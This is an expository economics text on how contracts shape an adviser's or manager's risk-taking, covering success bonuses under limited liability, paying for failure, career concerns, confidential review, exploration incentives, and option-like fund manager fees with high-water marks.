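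The manager takes too little risk when changing the risk barely affects the average return. A high threshold would encourage even a lazy manager to gamble, and her results would then be hard to tell from those of a diligent one. So the investor sets a low threshold, and the manager plays safe to make sure of reaching it. When changing the risk lowers the average return a lot, the investor sets a high threshold and the manager takes too much risk. Palomino and Prat prove this only for the limiting case in which effort is a small burden to the manager and has a small effect.

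None of this justifies the success-only bonus in the running example. In Palomino and Prat's model, a diligent manager always has a risky portfolio worth buying, so the investor never needs to pay her to pass one up. But the adviser should not recommend the risky choice in three cases out of four.

### Paying for bad news

Levitt and Snyder's conclusion also changes if the principal can cancel a project when the agent warns him. An agent who gets nothing for a cancelled project won't admit that it is going badly, so the principal has to pay her for bad news. Levitt and Snyder show that this payment should lie between her pay for failure and her pay for success. If failure pays zero and the principal wants to cancel whenever the chance of success is below some cutoff z, he must pay her z times the bonus when he cancels. This is the same condition as in the threshold formula.

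Cancellation makes hard work more expensive to reward. Nobody learns how a cancelled project would have ended, and the agent gets the same pay whether she worked hard or not. Suppose careless work gives a project a chance of success drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and careful work gives it the better of two such draws. If careful work costs her the equivalent of 1 in pay, Levitt and Snyder's formula gives a bonus of 6 when the principal never cancels. If he cancels every project with a chance of success below 50%, the bonus doubles to 12 and she gets 6 for a cancellation. If he cancels every project below 75%, she gets 38.4 for a success and 28.8 for a cancellation.

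With the stakes in the running example, the break-even point is a 75% chance of success. Levitt and Snyder prove that the principal should still let some projects below it continue if he wants the agent to work hard. A project with a 74% chance of success loses him only 4 on average, and letting it run makes her pay depend more on her effort. But he will be tempted to cancel it once she warns him. If he can't commit in advance to letting such projects run, he may do better not to ask for warnings. One solution is to leave the decision to the agent. Given the same three payments, she will cancel exactly the projects that he would have committed to cancelling.

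### Why good investigation is expensive

The agent in Levitt and Snyder's model sees the warning sign without effort. If the adviser has to work to learn p, limited liability makes her advice much more expensive. Suppose investigating costs her 0.4 per case in the running example. A principal who could charge her for failures would offer her a 3.2% share of his gains and losses, or (3.2, −9.6, 0). She would expect to earn 0.4, just covering her cost, and he would keep 12.1 of the 12.5 that her advice is worth.

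If he can't charge her, he must add 9.6 to every payment, which gives (12.8, 0, 9.6). The wage bill rises to 10 per case, 25 times the cost of the investigation, and he keeps only 2.5. If investigating cost her 0.5, the wage bill would use up all the value of her advice.

Most of this money goes on safe pay, so the principal can do better by cutting it and accepting a lower threshold. Under (7.2, 0, 4.8), the adviser still finds it just worthwhile to investigate, but she now recommends any project with at least a 67% chance of success. The value of her advice falls to about 11.1, but the wage bill falls to 5.2, so the principal keeps 5.9. This is close to the best he can do. He knowingly makes her a little too willing to take risks because perfect alignment would cost him more in wages than he would gain from better advice.

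If success brings 300 and failure costs 100, he makes her too cautious instead. The efficient threshold is then 25%, and the aligned contract, (12.8, 0, 3.2), costs him 6.8 per case. He does better with (7.2, 0, 2.4), which costs only 4 and raises her threshold to 33%. In both examples, he saves money by cutting the reward for what an adviser who knew nothing would do. Under this contract, that adviser would recommend every project, so he pays less for success. In the original example, that adviser would always choose the safe option, so he paid less for that.

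These examples help explain why Lambert found that an executive who must gather information may take either too many risks or too few. Malcomson (2011), in *Do Managers with Limited Liability Take More Risky Decisions?*, reaches a similar conclusion in a model with many possible decisions. Many people blamed the 2008 financial crisis on bonuses combined with limited liability, an argument Malcomson calls incomplete because owners know that their managers have limited liability and can design contracts to counteract it. If information were free, a fixed salary plus a tiny share of the returns would be enough to do so.

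In Malcomson's main example, a manager researches how much a buyer might pay and then bids to supply him. A higher bid earns more if the buyer accepts it, but he is less likely to accept. The owner sees only the return and so can't base the manager's pay on a losing bid. Suppose her research can reveal that the buyer will pay at least a certain amount. A manager who has done the research will then tend to bid higher, so the owner reduces the reward for low winning bids, and the manager ends up bidding too high. If the research can instead reveal that the buyer will pay at most a certain amount, a manager who has done it will tend to bid lower. The owner then reduces the reward for high winning bids, and the manager bids too cautiously.

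Distortions in both directions also appear in models of longer relationships. In *Dynamic Asset Allocation with Hidden Volatility*, Feng and Westerfield (2017) find that the best contract can lead to projects that are too risky or too prudent. In *Incentives, project choice, and dynamic multitasking*, Szydlowski (2019) finds that investment can be too high or too low, but that choices are more efficient when the agent's expected future rewards are large. This makes sense because such an agent has more to lose.

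So limited liability doesn't always lead to more risk under a well-designed contract. But this doesn't justify (10, 0, 0), which is poorly designed to encourage investigation. Lindbeck and Weibull (2020), in *Delegation of Investment Decisions, and Optimal Remuneration of Agents*, show this for investments with any number of possible results. Their agent decides how much to learn and then whether to invest, and she receives a salary if she doesn't invest. Any payment above the salary is a bonus, and any payment below it is a penalty. If the contract has no penalties, she invests without learning anything, and if it has no bonuses, she neither learns anything nor invests. Lindbeck and Weibull say that a salary plus share options has the same flaw, because options pay out when the share price rises and cost the manager nothing when it falls.

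Under limited liability, the largest possible penalty is the loss of the whole salary, so the salary has to be large enough for that loss to matter. In one of Lindbeck and Weibull's examples, an investment of 100 is equally likely to double or disappear. The best contract pays the agent about 24 if the investment doubles, nothing if it disappears and 11 if she doesn't invest. After the cost of learning about the investment, she keeps about 14.5 on average, though she would have accepted 10. She invests if she thinks the chance of success is above 11/24, or 46%, which is slightly below the efficient threshold of 50%.

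They also find that the bonus should grow more slowly than the investor's gain. In another example, the agent receives about 38% of the gain when an investment returns 50%, but only 1.4% of a very rare thirtyfold gain. A plain profit share pays her far too much for the rare success and costs the investor about an eighth of his profit.

The threat of dismissal can largely replace a high salary. In the double-or-nothing example, if losing her job is as bad for the agent as losing 20, the best salary falls from 11 to less than 2, and the investor's expected profit rises from 25 to 36. This assumes that he can fire her at no cost to himself.

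### Rewarding a correct refusal

A principal who learns what happened to rejected projects can pay only for correct refusals. In the running example, this reduces the wage bill from 25 to 13 times the cost of investigation. Keppo and Li's venture capital example shows why the firm needs to pay for both kinds of correct advice. Half the risky projects are good, and these return 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%. For the bad ones, the probabilities are 60%, 20% and 20%. A junior employee can guess, or she can pay for a more accurate assessment, up to certainty about whether a project is good.

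Suppose the firm pays her a bonus only if she recommends a project and it returns 2. She would earn the bonus 40% of the time by recommending every project. If she found out exactly which projects were good and recommended only those, she would earn it 30% of the time. So investigating and recommending honestly would reduce her pay, even before subtracting the cost of investigating.

Suppose the firm also pays the bonus when she rejects a project that goes on to return 0. She still earns it 40% of the time by guessing, but 60% of the time if she is fully informed. With a bonus of one-sixth, the extra 20 percentage points are worth one-thirtieth to her, which is twice what full information costs. The firm pays nothing when a project returns 1, because good and bad projects are equally likely to return 1.

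A plain share of the returns spreads the same money over all positive returns, including uninformative ones. To get the employee to become fully informed, the firm would have to pay her a sixth of all returns, or 0.2 on average, which is the whole value of her advice. Under the best plain share, the firm therefore accepts a less accurate assessment.

Keppo and Li prove that a single bonus for both kinds of correct advice is enough if good and bad projects mirror each other in this way and higher returns are always stronger evidence of a good project. Otherwise, the best contract can reward a lower return but not a higher one. In another of their examples, good projects are three times as likely as bad ones to return 1.5, but both are equally likely to return 2. The firm should then pay the employee for a return of 1.5 but not for a return of 2.

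If the firm can't see what happens to rejected projects, Keppo and Li propose that it invest in a few projects at random, whatever the adviser recommends, and pay her only for those. If the firm did this with 1% of projects, her bonus would grow from one-sixth of the sum invested to nearly 17 times that sum, so, as they acknowledge, the scheme works only if there is no tight cap on what the firm can pay. A second opinion may be more practical. Martimort and Gromb argue in *The Organization of Delegated Expertise* that a principal should reward an expert when either the facts or other experts' recommendations confirm her advice.

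### When the bonus is worth the bad advice

A success-only bonus is the right contract if someone else decides whether to go ahead, the agent's hidden work raises the chance of success, and she can't pay for failures. It also works in Palomino and Prat's setting, where there is always a risk worth taking. It is a bad contract if the principal relies on her to tell him which projects to refuse. Many jobs involve both working on projects and advising which to refuse, and which task matters more depends on the stakes.

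If p is spread evenly, an adviser who recommends everything costs the principal L²/(2(G + L)) per case, compared with ideal advice. When success brings 900 and failure costs 100, this is only 5 per case. Raising the average chance of success by one percentage point is worth 10, so the bonus makes up for the bad advice if it gets her to work hard enough to add half a point. An investor backing cheap experiments with a large possible payoff may therefore lose little by paying only for success. In the running example, the bad advice costs 112.5 per case and each extra point is worth only 4. To make up for it, she would have to raise the average chance of success by 28 points, which few advisers can do.

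The principal can sometimes avoid this problem by giving the two tasks to different people. Levitt and Snyder point out that outside consultants are freer to deliver bad news because they did not help create the situation they are assessing. Once a consultant has helped to change the organisation, she has a stake in how the changes turn out, so the principal can no longer count on her to say that they are failing. Levitt and Snyder suggest that this may be why firms tend to hire consultants for short periods.

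## What if the adviser also fears being blamed for failure?

When a recommended risk fails, people can see that it failed and who recommended it, but usually nobody finds out when an adviser turns down a risk that would have paid off. An adviser who worries about her next job therefore has a reason to play safe that isn't in her contract. This strengthens the case for a success-only bonus, because the bonus encourages her to recommend risks.

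Economists say an adviser has career concerns when she cares how outcomes affect others' opinion of her ability. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) studies a worker whose employers learn about her ability from her results. Her wage depends on what they expect from her, so her performance today affects her future pay even if no contract links the two.

### Why reputation makes her cautious

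An adviser's reputation improves when her recommendation succeeds and suffers when it fails. If employers draw sensible conclusions, these gains and losses balance on average, but not for the risks she is least sure about.

Suppose half of all advisers are able, meaning their private information about projects is more reliable, and nobody, including the advisers, knows which ones. Half of all projects would succeed. An adviser recommends each project that she thinks has at least an even chance. With the numbers that Lukyanov and colleagues use to illustrate their model, 62.5% of her recommended projects succeed. Each success raises the market's estimate of the chance she is able from 50% to 56%, and each failure lowers it to 40%. The average across her recommendations is 0.625 × 56 + 0.375 × 40 = 50, so she expects no change in the estimate.

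But a project right at her threshold has only an even chance of success, and recommending it leaves her at 48 on average, two points below the 50 she would have after giving safe advice. She expects this loss because the market can't see her doubts and expects the project to do as well as her recommendations usually do. *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking* (Chen, 2015) traces this argument to an example of Holmström's and shows that it holds quite generally, unless the adviser likes gambling with her reputation.

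### How a bonus offsets the fear of blame

The earlier threshold for a success-only bonus b and a private cost of failure f was f / (b + f). Lukyanov and Vlasova also count the reputation that the adviser gains from a success. If this is worth u to her, and safe advice leaves her reputation unchanged, her threshold becomes

f / (u + b + f)

With a reputational gain of 2 and a loss of 6, she requires a 6/8 = 75% chance of success when there is no bonus. A bonus of 2 lowers this to 6/10 = 60%. The principal has to pay 4 to lower it to 50%, and 16 to lower it to 25%.

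Whether he should pay a bonus depends on his own stakes. If his efficient threshold is 60%, a bonus of 2 makes her choose exactly as he would. If it is 75%, as in the running example, her fear of blame already makes her careful enough, and any bonus makes her advice worse.

The principal may not know how much the adviser values her reputation, but he can see how often she recommends the risk. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bonus of 2 raises this frequency from 25% of cases to 40%. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove that a higher bonus always makes her recommend the risk more often, so he can adjust the bonus until he gets the frequency he wants. But to choose that frequency, he has to know how often good risks come along.

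Caring more about reputation doesn't by itself make this adviser more cautious. If her gain and loss both double, to 4 and 12, her threshold without a bonus is still 75%. But the same bonus of 2 now lowers it only to 12/18, or 67%.

The formula treats the gain of 2 and the loss of 6 as fixed, but they depend on how often the market expects the adviser to succeed. If each point of reputation is worth the same to her, gains of 2 and losses of 6 average out to zero only when 75% of her recommended risks succeed. Without a bonus, she recommends only risks with a better than 75% chance, so more than 75% succeed. A sensible market will then give her less credit for each success and blame her more for each failure, which raises her threshold again. This continues until she recommends no risks. With the bonus of 2, the gain and loss can match the market's expectations, because an adviser with a threshold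 of 60% may well succeed 75% of the time. So an adviser who otherwise cares only about her reputation will recommend risks only if she has some stake in their success, from a bonus or elsewhere.

### Do senior advisers play safer?

Lukyanov and Vlasova also ask whether advisers become more cautious as their reputations grow, a pattern they call reputational conservatism. They show that this happens if, at the adviser's threshold, a better reputation worsens the expected effect of a risky recommendation on her reputation. Roughly, failure has to become more damaging as her reputation grows, and any increase in the reward from success has to be too small to offset that.

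Suppose a junior adviser gains 2 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while a senior one gains 1 and loses 9. With a bonus of 2 for success, the junior recommends the risk only when p, its chance of success, is above 60%. The senior's threshold is 9/12, or 75%. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the junior recommends the risk in 40% of cases and is right 80% of the time, and the senior recommends it in 25% and is right 87.5% of the time. But if the senior gained 6 and lost 6, her threshold would be 6/14, or 43%, and she would recommend the risk more often than the junior. Lukyanov and Vlasova give a counterexample of this kind.

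Failure might hurt senior advisers more because people try harder to follow their advice. In *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback* (2025), Lukyanov and Vlasova study an expert who advises one client after another. Clients who trust her put more effort into carrying out her recommendations, so it is harder to blame them when a recommendation fails.

A single result barely changes people's minds about a well-known expert. In the model of Lukyanov and colleagues, an adviser with a threshold of 50% expects to lose 2 points of reputation on a borderline project if the market puts the chance that she is able at 50%. If the market puts it at 90%, she expects to lose only 1.2 points, and at 95% only 0.6. She will then be more cautious than a junior only if each point of reputation is worth much more to her.

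Other research on managers is mixed. *Managerial Career Concerns and Risk Management* (2008) presents a model in which managers with poor reputations worry most about keeping their jobs and are more likely to speculate early in their careers, while highly regarded managers don't speculate. But *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* reports, with support from a large sample, that mutual fund managers tend to increase their risk when they are either far ahead of their peers or far behind. Other things being equal, managers take less risk when their jobs are less secure, which suggests that fear of dismissal makes them cautious.

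### Paying for failure instead of success

In the 2025 version of their paper, Lukyanov and colleagues presented the success-only bonus as the tool for correcting an adviser's excessive caution. They have since rewritten the paper as *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, and now conclude that the principal can get the same advice more cheaply by paying the adviser when a recommended risk fails.

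Suppose p is spread evenly and the principal wants a threshold of 60%. He has to make recommending the risk more attractive to an adviser who thinks its chance of success is exactly 60%. He can raise her expected pay by 1 by offering either 1/0.6 = 1.67 for a success or 1/0.4 = 2.5 for a failure. The failure payment is larger, but he makes it less often, because the risks she recommends have chances between 60% and 100% and on average 80% of them succeed. The success payment costs him an average of 0.8 × 1.67 = 1.33 per risky recommendation, and the failure payment costs 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5.

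Success pay is expensive because most of it goes to recommendations that the adviser would have made anyway. She needs no encouragement to recommend a project with a 95% chance of success, but it will almost certainly earn her the bonus. Failure pay goes more often to the doubtful projects, where she does need encouragement. This argument holds as long as the average project she recommends is more likely to succeed than one at her threshold, which is true unless all her cases above the threshold are identical. It holds even if p is spread unevenly and she doesn't dislike risk.

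Here are the possible payments for the adviser who gains 2 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The last column gives her reward for hidden work that raises a recommended project's chance of success by ten percentage points.

| Added pay (success, failure, safe) | Her payoffs, including reputation | Threshold | Cost per risky recommendation | Value to her of ten more points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
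| None | (2, −6, 0) | 75% | 0 | 0.8 |
| Success-only bonus (2, 0, 0) | (4, −6, 0) | 60% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Volume commission (1.2, 1.2, 0) | (3.2, −4.8, 0) | 60% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Failure protection (0, 3, 0) | (2, −3, 0) | 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Even a volume commission is cheaper here than the success-only bonus. But failure protection reduces the adviser's reward for making a project succeed, while the bonus increases it. Lukyanov and colleagues leave hidden effort out of their model, so their comparison applies to advisers who judge projects but don't work on them.

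It also assumes that the principal can't reduce her salary. If he can, he may be able to recover the cost of a generous bonus that way, and the two schemes may then cost him the same overall.

In the paper's illustration, a success brings the organisation 10 and a failure costs it 10, so the efficient threshold is 50%. The adviser gains 0.4 from a success and loses 0.4 from a failure, so she would use the same threshold if she didn't care about her reputation. Her concern for her reputation raises it to 52.5%. The organisation's best policy is to lower it to 50.8%. Failure protection does this at an expected cost of 0.0051 per case, about 39% less than the 0.0084 for a success-only bonus.

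By the same formulas, perfect advice is worth 1.25 per case to the organisation, and it loses only about 0.013, or 1% of that, to the adviser's caution. Lukyanov and colleagues offer the illustration as a check on their model, not as evidence, and it doesn't show how much real organisations would save.

### Why the principal should leave some caution in place

In the illustration, the organisation stops at 50.8%, just short of the efficient threshold of 50%. Lukyanov and colleagues prove that full correction is never the best policy. With a threshold slightly above the efficient one, the principal loses almost no value from forgone projects but spends less on failure pay, because a more cautious target requires a smaller payment.

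Suppose a success brings the principal 100 and a failure costs him 150, so his efficient threshold is 60%. Without added pay, the adviser in the table uses 75%, and her caution costs him 2.8 per case. Failure protection of 3 lowers her threshold to 60% and costs 0.24 per case. Protection of 2.87 lowers it only to 61%, but costs him about 0.218 plus 0.0125 from the projects she wrongly rejects. The total is 0.231, slightly less than the 0.24. When the projects' stakes are small compared with the adviser's career, the best policy may be to pay nothing and accept her caution.

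Organisations often find it hard to pay people after a visible failure because other employees may object, the payment may look bad in public, or a clawback rule may forbid it. Lukyanov and colleagues show that if failure pay is capped, the principal should use all the failure pay the cap allows before he adds a success bonus. In the example, with a cap of 1, he must add a success bonus of 1.33 to get a threshold of 60%. This costs him 1.27 per risky recommendation, compared with 0.6 with no cap and 1.6 with a success-only bonus.

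The cap makes bold advice more expensive, so the principal settles for more cautious advice. Two organisations with equally good advisers and projects may therefore take different amounts of risk simply because only one of them can protect people who fail. The cautious one may still be well run, since it may have ruled out the cheaper form of pay for other reasons.

### What a veto does to the adviser

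Many organisations review risky recommendations before acting on them, which Lukyanov and Vlasova call gatekeeping. In their basic model, the chance of a veto doesn't affect the adviser's threshold. Gatekeeping only reduces the number of risks that go ahead and slows the market's learning about her ability.

In the February 2026 version, however, Lukyanov and Vlasova find that stricter gatekeeping makes the adviser more cautious. The result differs because the payoffs have changed. A vetoed recommendation now earns her nothing, while safe advice earns her the full value of her reputation. Suppose that value is 10, and that it rises to 12 after a success and falls to 4 after a failure. With a bonus of 2 and a principal who always follows her advice, she recommends the risk only if its chance of success is at least 60%. That threshold rises to 71% if he vetoes one risky recommendation in ten,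 and to 85% if he vetoes two in ten. If he vetoes three in ten, she never recommends the risk.

This is an extreme assumption, because few advisers would lose their whole reputation over one veto. If she lost 1 instead of 10 from a veto, vetoing two recommendations in ten would raise her threshold only to 62.5%. An organisation that wants bold proposals and strict review can probably have both, as long as people don't hold a veto against the adviser.

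Review can even make an adviser bolder if outsiders don't learn about vetoes. Lukyanov and colleagues consider a reviewer who catches some bad projects and never blocks a good one. If outsiders see each veto, a veto damages the adviser's reputation as much as a failure would, since both show that she recommended a bad project. If the review is confidential, outsiders see only that no project went ahead, and can't tell whether she advised against it or the reviewer vetoed it.

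Suppose the reviewer catches a fifth of the bad projects in the earlier example, where a failure lowers the market's estimate from 50% to 40%. Under confidential review, the estimate after no launch is 49.3%. The adviser's expected loss from recommending a borderline project rather than advising against it falls from 2 points to 0.4. Secrecy therefore replaces some of the failure protection the principal would otherwise have to buy. The principal can also pay the adviser after a veto instead of after a failure, which costs the same and may be easier to justify.

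The case for confidential review holds only when the reviewer catches few bad projects. Review also spares the adviser some of her own losses on bad projects, which makes her even more willing to recommend risks. In the illustration with stakes of 10, she needs no further encouragement once a confidential reviewer catches about 5% of bad projects, or an open one about 7%. If review is stricter than that, she recommends too many risks and the principal has to pay her for safe advice, a problem that confidentiality can make worse.

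### When failure protection backfires

All of these remedies assume that the adviser is already too cautious. Suppose the principal thinks she would lose 6 in reputation from a failure, when she would actually lose 2. If he gives her failure protection of 3, her payoffs are (2, 1, 0), and she recommends every project because even a failure leaves her better off than safe advice. A success-only bonus of 2 would give her payoffs of (4, −2, 0) and a threshold of 33%. With an efficient threshold of 60% and stakes of 100 and 150, the principal loses 8.9 per case with the bonus and 45 with failure protection. Although failure protection is cheaper if he judges her fears correctly, it is much more dangerous if he overestimates them.

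Career concerns may also make the adviser take too many risks. Chen shows that this always happens when she privately knows how able she is. In Chen's model, ability affects whether the risk succeeds, as it does for a lawyer who takes a case to trial or a doctor who operates. An able person is more confident of success, so taking the risk is a sign of ability. Under a natural condition on success rates, her reputation is higher after a failed risk than after a safe choice. Both a success bonus and failure protection would then make her advice worse, because she already takes too many risks.

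The two models differ in what people learn from safe advice. Safe advice reveals nothing about the adviser's ability when nobody knows it, but if she knows it herself, alert clients will ask why she avoided the risk. In *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback*, Lukyanov and Vlasova assume that the expert knows her own ability but that safe advice leaves her reputation unchanged. Their finding that trusted experts play safe therefore depends on clients not asking why she avoided the risk.

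Chen suggests that in organisations that monitor their staff closely and evaluate them often, employers may know as much about an adviser's ability as she does. A self-employed adviser, or one who works at arm's length from her clients, probably knows more about her ability than they do. The gap may also grow with experience, as she sees more of her own results. So a principal who hires an experienced outside consultant has less reason to assume that fear of blame will keep her careful. He should check whether her past recommendations were too timid or too bold before he tries to correct either.

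The effect can also change once a project is under way. In *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, Halac and Kremer (2018) study managers who learn privately that a project is going badly but would harm their reputations by giving it up. Bank managers, for example, may renew bad loans to avoid admitting that the borrowers can't repay. A manager who was reluctant to start a risky project may therefore also be reluctant to stop it.

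Job security doesn't affect everyone the same way either. Garfinkel, Kim and Lee (2013), in *The Interactive Influence of External and Internal Governance on Risk Taking*, look at two court decisions that made chief executives' jobs safer by making it easier for companies in Delaware to resist takeovers. Younger chief executives responded by taking more risk, while older ones took less. Protection from takeovers covers executives who do as little as possible as well as those who try something risky and fail, and the older executives may have used it to do as little as possible.

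### Tolerating early failure

The principal may want an adviser to take worthwhile risks and also to work hard. Chade and Swinkels (2024), in *Initiative*, study the best contract for achieving both. A very bad result suggests that the adviser was lazy, but also that she took the risk. A middling result suggests that she worked but avoided the risk. Compared with a contract designed only to encourage effort, the best contract therefore tends to punish bad results less, pay less for middling ones and pay more for very good ones.

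When the work lasts longer, the principal can tolerate early failure and reward later success. Gustavo Manso analysed this in a 2011 two-period model in which an agent either uses a familiar method or tries a new one. According to Chade and Swinkels's summary, the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates early failure and sometimes even rewards it, because early failure is evidence that the agent tried something new.

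To see why, suppose the familiar method earns 10 in each period. The new one has a 40% chance of working, and earns 20 in each period if it works and nothing if it fails. After a failure, the agent goes back to the familiar method. Trying the new method earns 8 on average in the first period and 14 in the second, or 22 in total, compared with 20 for the familiar one. An agent with a share of the profits from both periods gains little by exploring and may earn nothing in the first period. If she gets a share of only the second period's profits, exploring raises her expected pay by 40% and can't reduce it.

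But this second contract also leads her to explore when she shouldn't. If the new method has only a 10% chance of working, trying it earns just 13 on average over the two periods. She will still try it, because it raises the average second-period profit from 10 to 11 and she bears none of the first-period loss. The contract is useful only if the principal already believes exploration is worthwhile.

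Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested such contracts in a laboratory at Harvard Business School, with 379 participants across all their experiments. In the main experiment, each participant ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 periods and chose its location, the price, and the recipe and colour of the lemonade. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a recipe that worked fairly well in the business district and mentioned that he had never tried anywhere else. The most profitable location was the school, but only with a very different recipe and price. Moving there without changing at least two other choices was likely to reduce profits at first.

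Ederer and Manso paid participants in an experimental currency, the franc, worth one cent. One group received a fixed wage of 50 francs per period, a second received half the profits from all 20 periods, and a third received half the profits from only the last 10.

| Pay | Participants | Share who ended in the best location |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 40% |
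| Half of profits in the last 10 periods | 47 | 80% |

In the first 10 periods, participants paid a share of late profits chose a new location 80% of the time, compared with 50% for those paid a share of all profits. The fixed-wage group also explored a lot, but less systematically. Only 55% kept careful notes on their choices and profits, compared with 82% of those paid a share of late profits.

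The group paid half of all profits was on a proportional scheme, but it did the worst of the three groups. Ederer and Manso find that the more risk-averse people in this group were less likely to discover the best strategy and earned lower profits. So risk aversion, like loss aversion, can make people too cautious under a proportional scheme.

Nobody's career was at stake in the experiment, but one variation came closer to testing the fear of blame. Ederer and Manso told some participants with a share of late profits that the experiment would end early if they earned too little in the first 10 periods. Only 45% of them found the best location, compared with 65% of participants who faced the same threat but would receive compensation if the experiment ended early. The threat of early termination removed most of the contract's benefit, and the promise of compensation restored part of it.

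Exploration was the best strategy in this game, so the experiment couldn't show how much money such a contract wastes when the familiar method is better. The AEA RCT Registry lists a replication, still under way in March 2026, with at least 379 people in Shanghai and at least 144 at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

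## What if the adviser can choose the size of the gamble?

So far the adviser has judged risks of a fixed size. Fund managers, traders and chief executives also decide how much to risk. If they share in the gains but not the losses, they have a reason to risk more.

Such a share works like a call option, which is the right to buy something at a price fixed in advance. A manager who runs a fund of 100 and receives 20% of any gain in effect has a free option to buy a fifth of the fund for 20. If the fund grows to 110, that fifth is worth 22 and she makes 2. If the fund shrinks, she leaves the option unused and loses nothing.

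An option is worth more when outcomes vary more. On an even bet that raises or lowers the fund by 10%, the manager earns 2% of the fund half the time, so her fee averages 1%. On an even bet of plus or minus 30%, it averages 3%. The investor expects no gain from either bet, so on average the fee comes out of his capital. The manager would prefer even a bet with equal chances of gaining 30% or losing 40% to the 10% bet, because her fee would still average 3%, although the investor would lose 5% on average before paying it. If she also had to pay 20% of any loss, she would expect to earn nothing from the two fair bets and to lose 1% of the fund's value on the third.

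Many hedge funds charge this kind of fee. According to *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007), a fairly common arrangement is 1 to 2 per cent of the assets each year plus 20 per cent of the return above a benchmark.

A fixed bonus for reaching a target can encourage or discourage risk, depending on whether the manager is below or above the target. If a manager earns 10 for ending the year at 100 or more, and her fund stands at 95 in December, she will take an even bet of plus or minus 5. If it stands at 105, she will avoid any bet that could take it below 100.

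### Does risk aversion cancel the incentive?

Most people dislike risk, so an adviser might turn down large gambles even if her contract rewards them. Economists often describe a person who dislikes risk with square-root utility, where the value she places on an amount of money is its square root. A payment of 100 is then worth only twice as much to her as a payment of 25.

As before, her caution makes no difference under (10, 0, 0). It also doesn't affect her choice between the two fair bets. The smaller bet pays her 2 or nothing and the larger pays her 6 or nothing, with the same chances, so she prefers the larger bet however much she dislikes risk.

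An adviser's risk aversion affects her recommendations when she is paid for safe advice. In the running example, a contract of (10, 0, 7.5) gives a risk-neutral adviser the efficient threshold of 75%. An adviser with square-root utility values the safe pay at √7.5 = 2.74 and the success pay at √10 = 3.16, so she recommends the risk only if its chance of success is at least 2.74/3.16, or 87%. Her extra caution costs the principal about 2.7 per case. Cutting the safe pay to 5.6 would restore the 75% threshold and save him money.

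But he has to know how wealthy she is. If she has savings of 100, her total wealth under the same contract ranges from 100 to 110, and she is almost risk-neutral over that range. Her threshold is then 75.4%, and cutting her safe pay to 5.6 would make her too bold.

### How an option can make a manager cautious

Once an option has gained some value, its holder has something to lose. Suppose the manager who receives 20% of the gains above 100 has a fund worth 120 shortly before the year ends. If she sells everything now, she earns 4. If she makes one last bet of plus or minus 30, the fund will end at 150 or 90, and she will earn 10 or nothing. Her payments are (10, 0, 4). Leaving aside her fee, the investor wants her to bet if the chance of success is above 50%.

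A risk-neutral manager takes the bet whenever its chance of success is above 40%, because she doesn't bear the last 10 of the investor's loss. If she has square-root utility and no savings, she needs a 63% chance, because she would lose everything she has earned if the bet failed. With the same utility and savings of 100, she needs only 41%. So the same option can make her too cautious or too bold, depending on her savings.

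A plain share of the fund would have made the manager without savings less cautious. A thirtieth of the whole fund is also worth 4 when the fund stands at 120, but it would pay her 5 after a success and 3 after a failure, so her threshold would be 53%. She avoids bets because the option magnifies their effect on her pay.

Stephen Ross (2004), in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness*, works out when each effect dominates. The floor under an option makes risk more attractive, while the magnification makes it less attractive. The option also makes the manager richer, which may change her attitude to risk in either direction. Ross proves that no pay schedule makes everyone more willing, or everyone less willing, to take risks.

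Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, studies a risk-averse manager who can choose any gamble by trading throughout the year and is paid at the end with an option on the fund. Carpenter finds that under the manager's best strategy, the fund finishes either far above the value at which the option starts to pay or far below it.

When the fund is at 120, the square-root manager without savings would refuse an even bet of plus or minus 30. But she would accept a fair bet with a 60% chance of taking the fund to 200 and a 40% chance of losing all of it. Her pay would be 20 or nothing, which is worth 0.6 × √20 = 2.68 to her, compared with √4 = 2 if she stopped. She would likewise accept a fair bet between 0 and 200 from any fund value in between. The larger gamble appeals to her because she can lose no more than her 4 however far the fund falls, and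 only a large gamble takes full advantage of that limit.

When the fund is far enough above its starting point, the magnification becomes the stronger effect. Suppose a more cautious manager has savings of 10 and her fund has reached 150, so her option is also worth 10. If the fund moves by 1%, her pay changes by 0.3, or 1.5% of her total wealth of 20. To keep her wealth as steady as she would in her own account, she has to take less risk in the fund than in that account. If the investor doubles her share to 40%, a 1% move in the fund changes her wealth by 2%, so she reduces the fund's risk by a further quarter. Carpenter proves more generally that, under common assumptions about risk aversion, granting a manager more options leads her to take less risk.

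After heavy losses, the manager does the opposite, letting the fund's volatility rise without limit as its value approaches zero. The lecture notes *Managerial Risk Incentives* add that the whole argument assumes she can't sell the option or trade against it on her own account. If she could, she would lock in its value and then make the fund as volatile as possible, since that raises the price she can get. The evidence on executives is mixed, according to *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, though several studies link larger option grants to more volatile share prices.

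### How a long horizon restrains risk

Annual fees are also flawed because later losses don't cancel earlier fees. If a fund rises from 100 to 130 in one year and falls to 91 the next, its manager keeps the 6 she earned in the first year, although the investor has lost money over the two years. If the fund then recovers to 118, the manager earns another 5.4 for regaining money she had lost.

Hedge funds usually deal with the recovery through a high-water mark, under which the manager earns her share only when the fund passes its previous peak. In the example, she earns nothing for the recovery because the fund is still below 130. But she keeps the first 6, so the contract is still a series of options.

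Panageas and Westerfield (2009), in *High-water marks*, prove that even a risk-neutral manager limits her risk under such a contract if it has no fixed end date. She holds a constant fraction of the fund in risky assets, as an investor with a moderate dislike of risk would. They conclude that option-like pay encourages unlimited risk only when the horizon is fixed.

She holds back because of her future fees. If the fund has fallen to half its peak, one fair double-or-nothing bet gives her a 50% chance of getting back to the peak and a 50% chance of losing the fund. If she can choose investments that beat the interest rate on average, she will usually do better by rebuilding the fund gradually. So a fund at half its peak is worth more than half as much to her as one at its peak, and she has no reason to take the bet.

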